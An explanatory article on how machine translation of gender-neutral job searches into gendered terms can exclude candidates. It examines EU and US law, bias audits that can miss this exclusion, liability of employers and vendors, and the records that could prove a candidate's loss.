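The European Union's *Directive to strengthen the application of the principle of equal pay* (2023), known as the Pay Transparency Directive, has a separate rule on job titles. Under Article 5(3), as the law firm CMS summarises it, employers must make job advertisements and job titles gender-neutral and recruit without discriminating. According to its recitals, the directive should also cover job applicants. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put it into national law, according to the National Law Review.

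Article 5(3) doesn't mention automatic translation, but it makes the employer responsible for ensuring neutrality. An employer that publishes a machine-translated advertisement for an "enfermera" would therefore probably be in breach, just as if its staff had written it. The case against the employer is weaker if a jobseeker's own browser translates a neutral English advertisement, since the employer neither chose nor published the Spanish word.

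The directive's duty to recruit without discriminating could cover a translated search query, even though the query is neither an advertisement nor a job title the employer gives to a post. But the directive's purpose is equal pay, so the general ban on indirect discrimination is a firmer basis for a claim.

German courts can take a single gendered word seriously. In 2022, the regional labour court of Schleswig-Holstein awarded €7,800 to a man who was rejected after answering an online advertisement for a "Sekretärin" (female secretary). He could quote the word in court because the employer had used it openly, whereas a candidate never sees the gendered word in a translated query.

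### Would a bias audit find the fault?

The best-known audit requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex.

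The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. The audit requirement therefore doesn't cover a recruiter's search of a database for people who haven't applied, which is the most typical version of the nurse search.

If the recruiter searches among applicants, the audit could find the fault or miss it completely. The table combines the nurse example with the similar engineer example, leaves out inclusive and neutral titles, and assumes that everyone's title matches their sex.

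| Search | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse", translated as "enfermera" | 150 of 150 | 0 of 40 | 0 |
| "engineer", translated as "ingeniero" | 0 of 40 | 150 of 150 | 0 |
| Both searches together | 150 of 190 (79%) | 150 of 190 (79%) | 1.00 |

Each search excludes everyone of one sex, yet the combined ratio is a perfect 1.00. The rules don't require a separate ratio for each occupation, so an auditor could publish only the combined ratio and still comply.

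For tools that score candidates, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median. Someone the search never retrieved has no score, so they may be missing from the calculation.

A better measure is recall for each gender, calculated on the same artificial profiles. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys calculated it for a synthetic dataset. They could do this only because the dataset came with unbiased scores, which real applicants don't have.

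The same study is a reason to be cautious when a vendor promises to remove gender from CVs. The researchers trained software to guess each person's gender from a short biography and other CV data. The software was right at least 97% of the time before names, pronouns and titles were removed from the biographies, and still right 75% to 80% of the time afterwards.

Other American rules rely less on audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. It also requires them to tell people when they use AI in hiring. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, don't require testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how well. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and then delayed it, so employers there need to check which version is in force.

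### Who is responsible

The employer is the most obvious target for a discrimination claim, even if it bought the software and didn't know that the software translated anything. In 2004, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer is generally responsible when an outside body, in that case the public employment agency, publishes a non-gender-neutral job advertisement for it. A court could well apply the same reasoning to a search that the employer leaves to a vendor.

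Vendors may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a claimant alleging race, age and disability discrimination could proceed against the software company as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling was preliminary and did not involve translation, but a vendor that decides which profiles a recruiter sees is in a similar position.

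Under the AI Act, the vendor is normally the "provider" and has most of the duties. An employer that builds its own candidate search from a search engine and a translation service becomes the provider. An employer could easily take on this role by accident, since both parts are cheap and neither is high-risk on its own.

The translation company's role depends mostly on its contract. When a high-risk system includes another company's component, the 2026 regulation requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. For machine translation, the agreement could cover whether the model can return both gendered forms and how much notice the translation company gives before changing it.

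Free and open-source components don't need such an agreement, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A vendor that uses a small open translation model may therefore have nobody to ask about the model, and has to do its own testing.

### Records that could prove the loss

A search log normally lists the people the system found. The excluded nurse isn't in it, so even a complete list of results can't show him why he is missing. He or an auditor needs enough information to run the search again.

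| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| The recruiter's words and the exact query sent to the index | Which gendered forms the system searched for |
| The translator's version and settings, and any stored translation | Whether the translator chose the form, and whether it would do so again |
| The stemmer, filters and cut-off in use that day | Why the other form didn't match or ranked too low |
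| The number of suitable profiles in the database with each form | Who the search could have found |
| The number of results with each form, in total and above the cut-off | How large the loss was |
| A dated copy of the index, or the means to rebuild it | Whether a particular person appears when the search uses every form |
| Past audits, complaints and repairs the vendor offered | What the employer knew and which alternatives it had |

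The first two records matter most because the translator's output may change later. Counts for each form take up little space and contain no names, so an employer can keep them long after it has to delete the CVs.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for a candidate who has no reason to suspect discrimination. California's regulations require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The AI Act also doesn't explicitly require recruitment logs to include the translated query, so an employer should ask for this in its contract with the vendor.

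An excluded candidate in the EU may make more progress with help from a national equality body. Under the 2026 regulation, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can request AI Act documentation from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. That authority can demand it from the vendor or employer. There may be little documentation to request until the high-risk duties start in December 2027.
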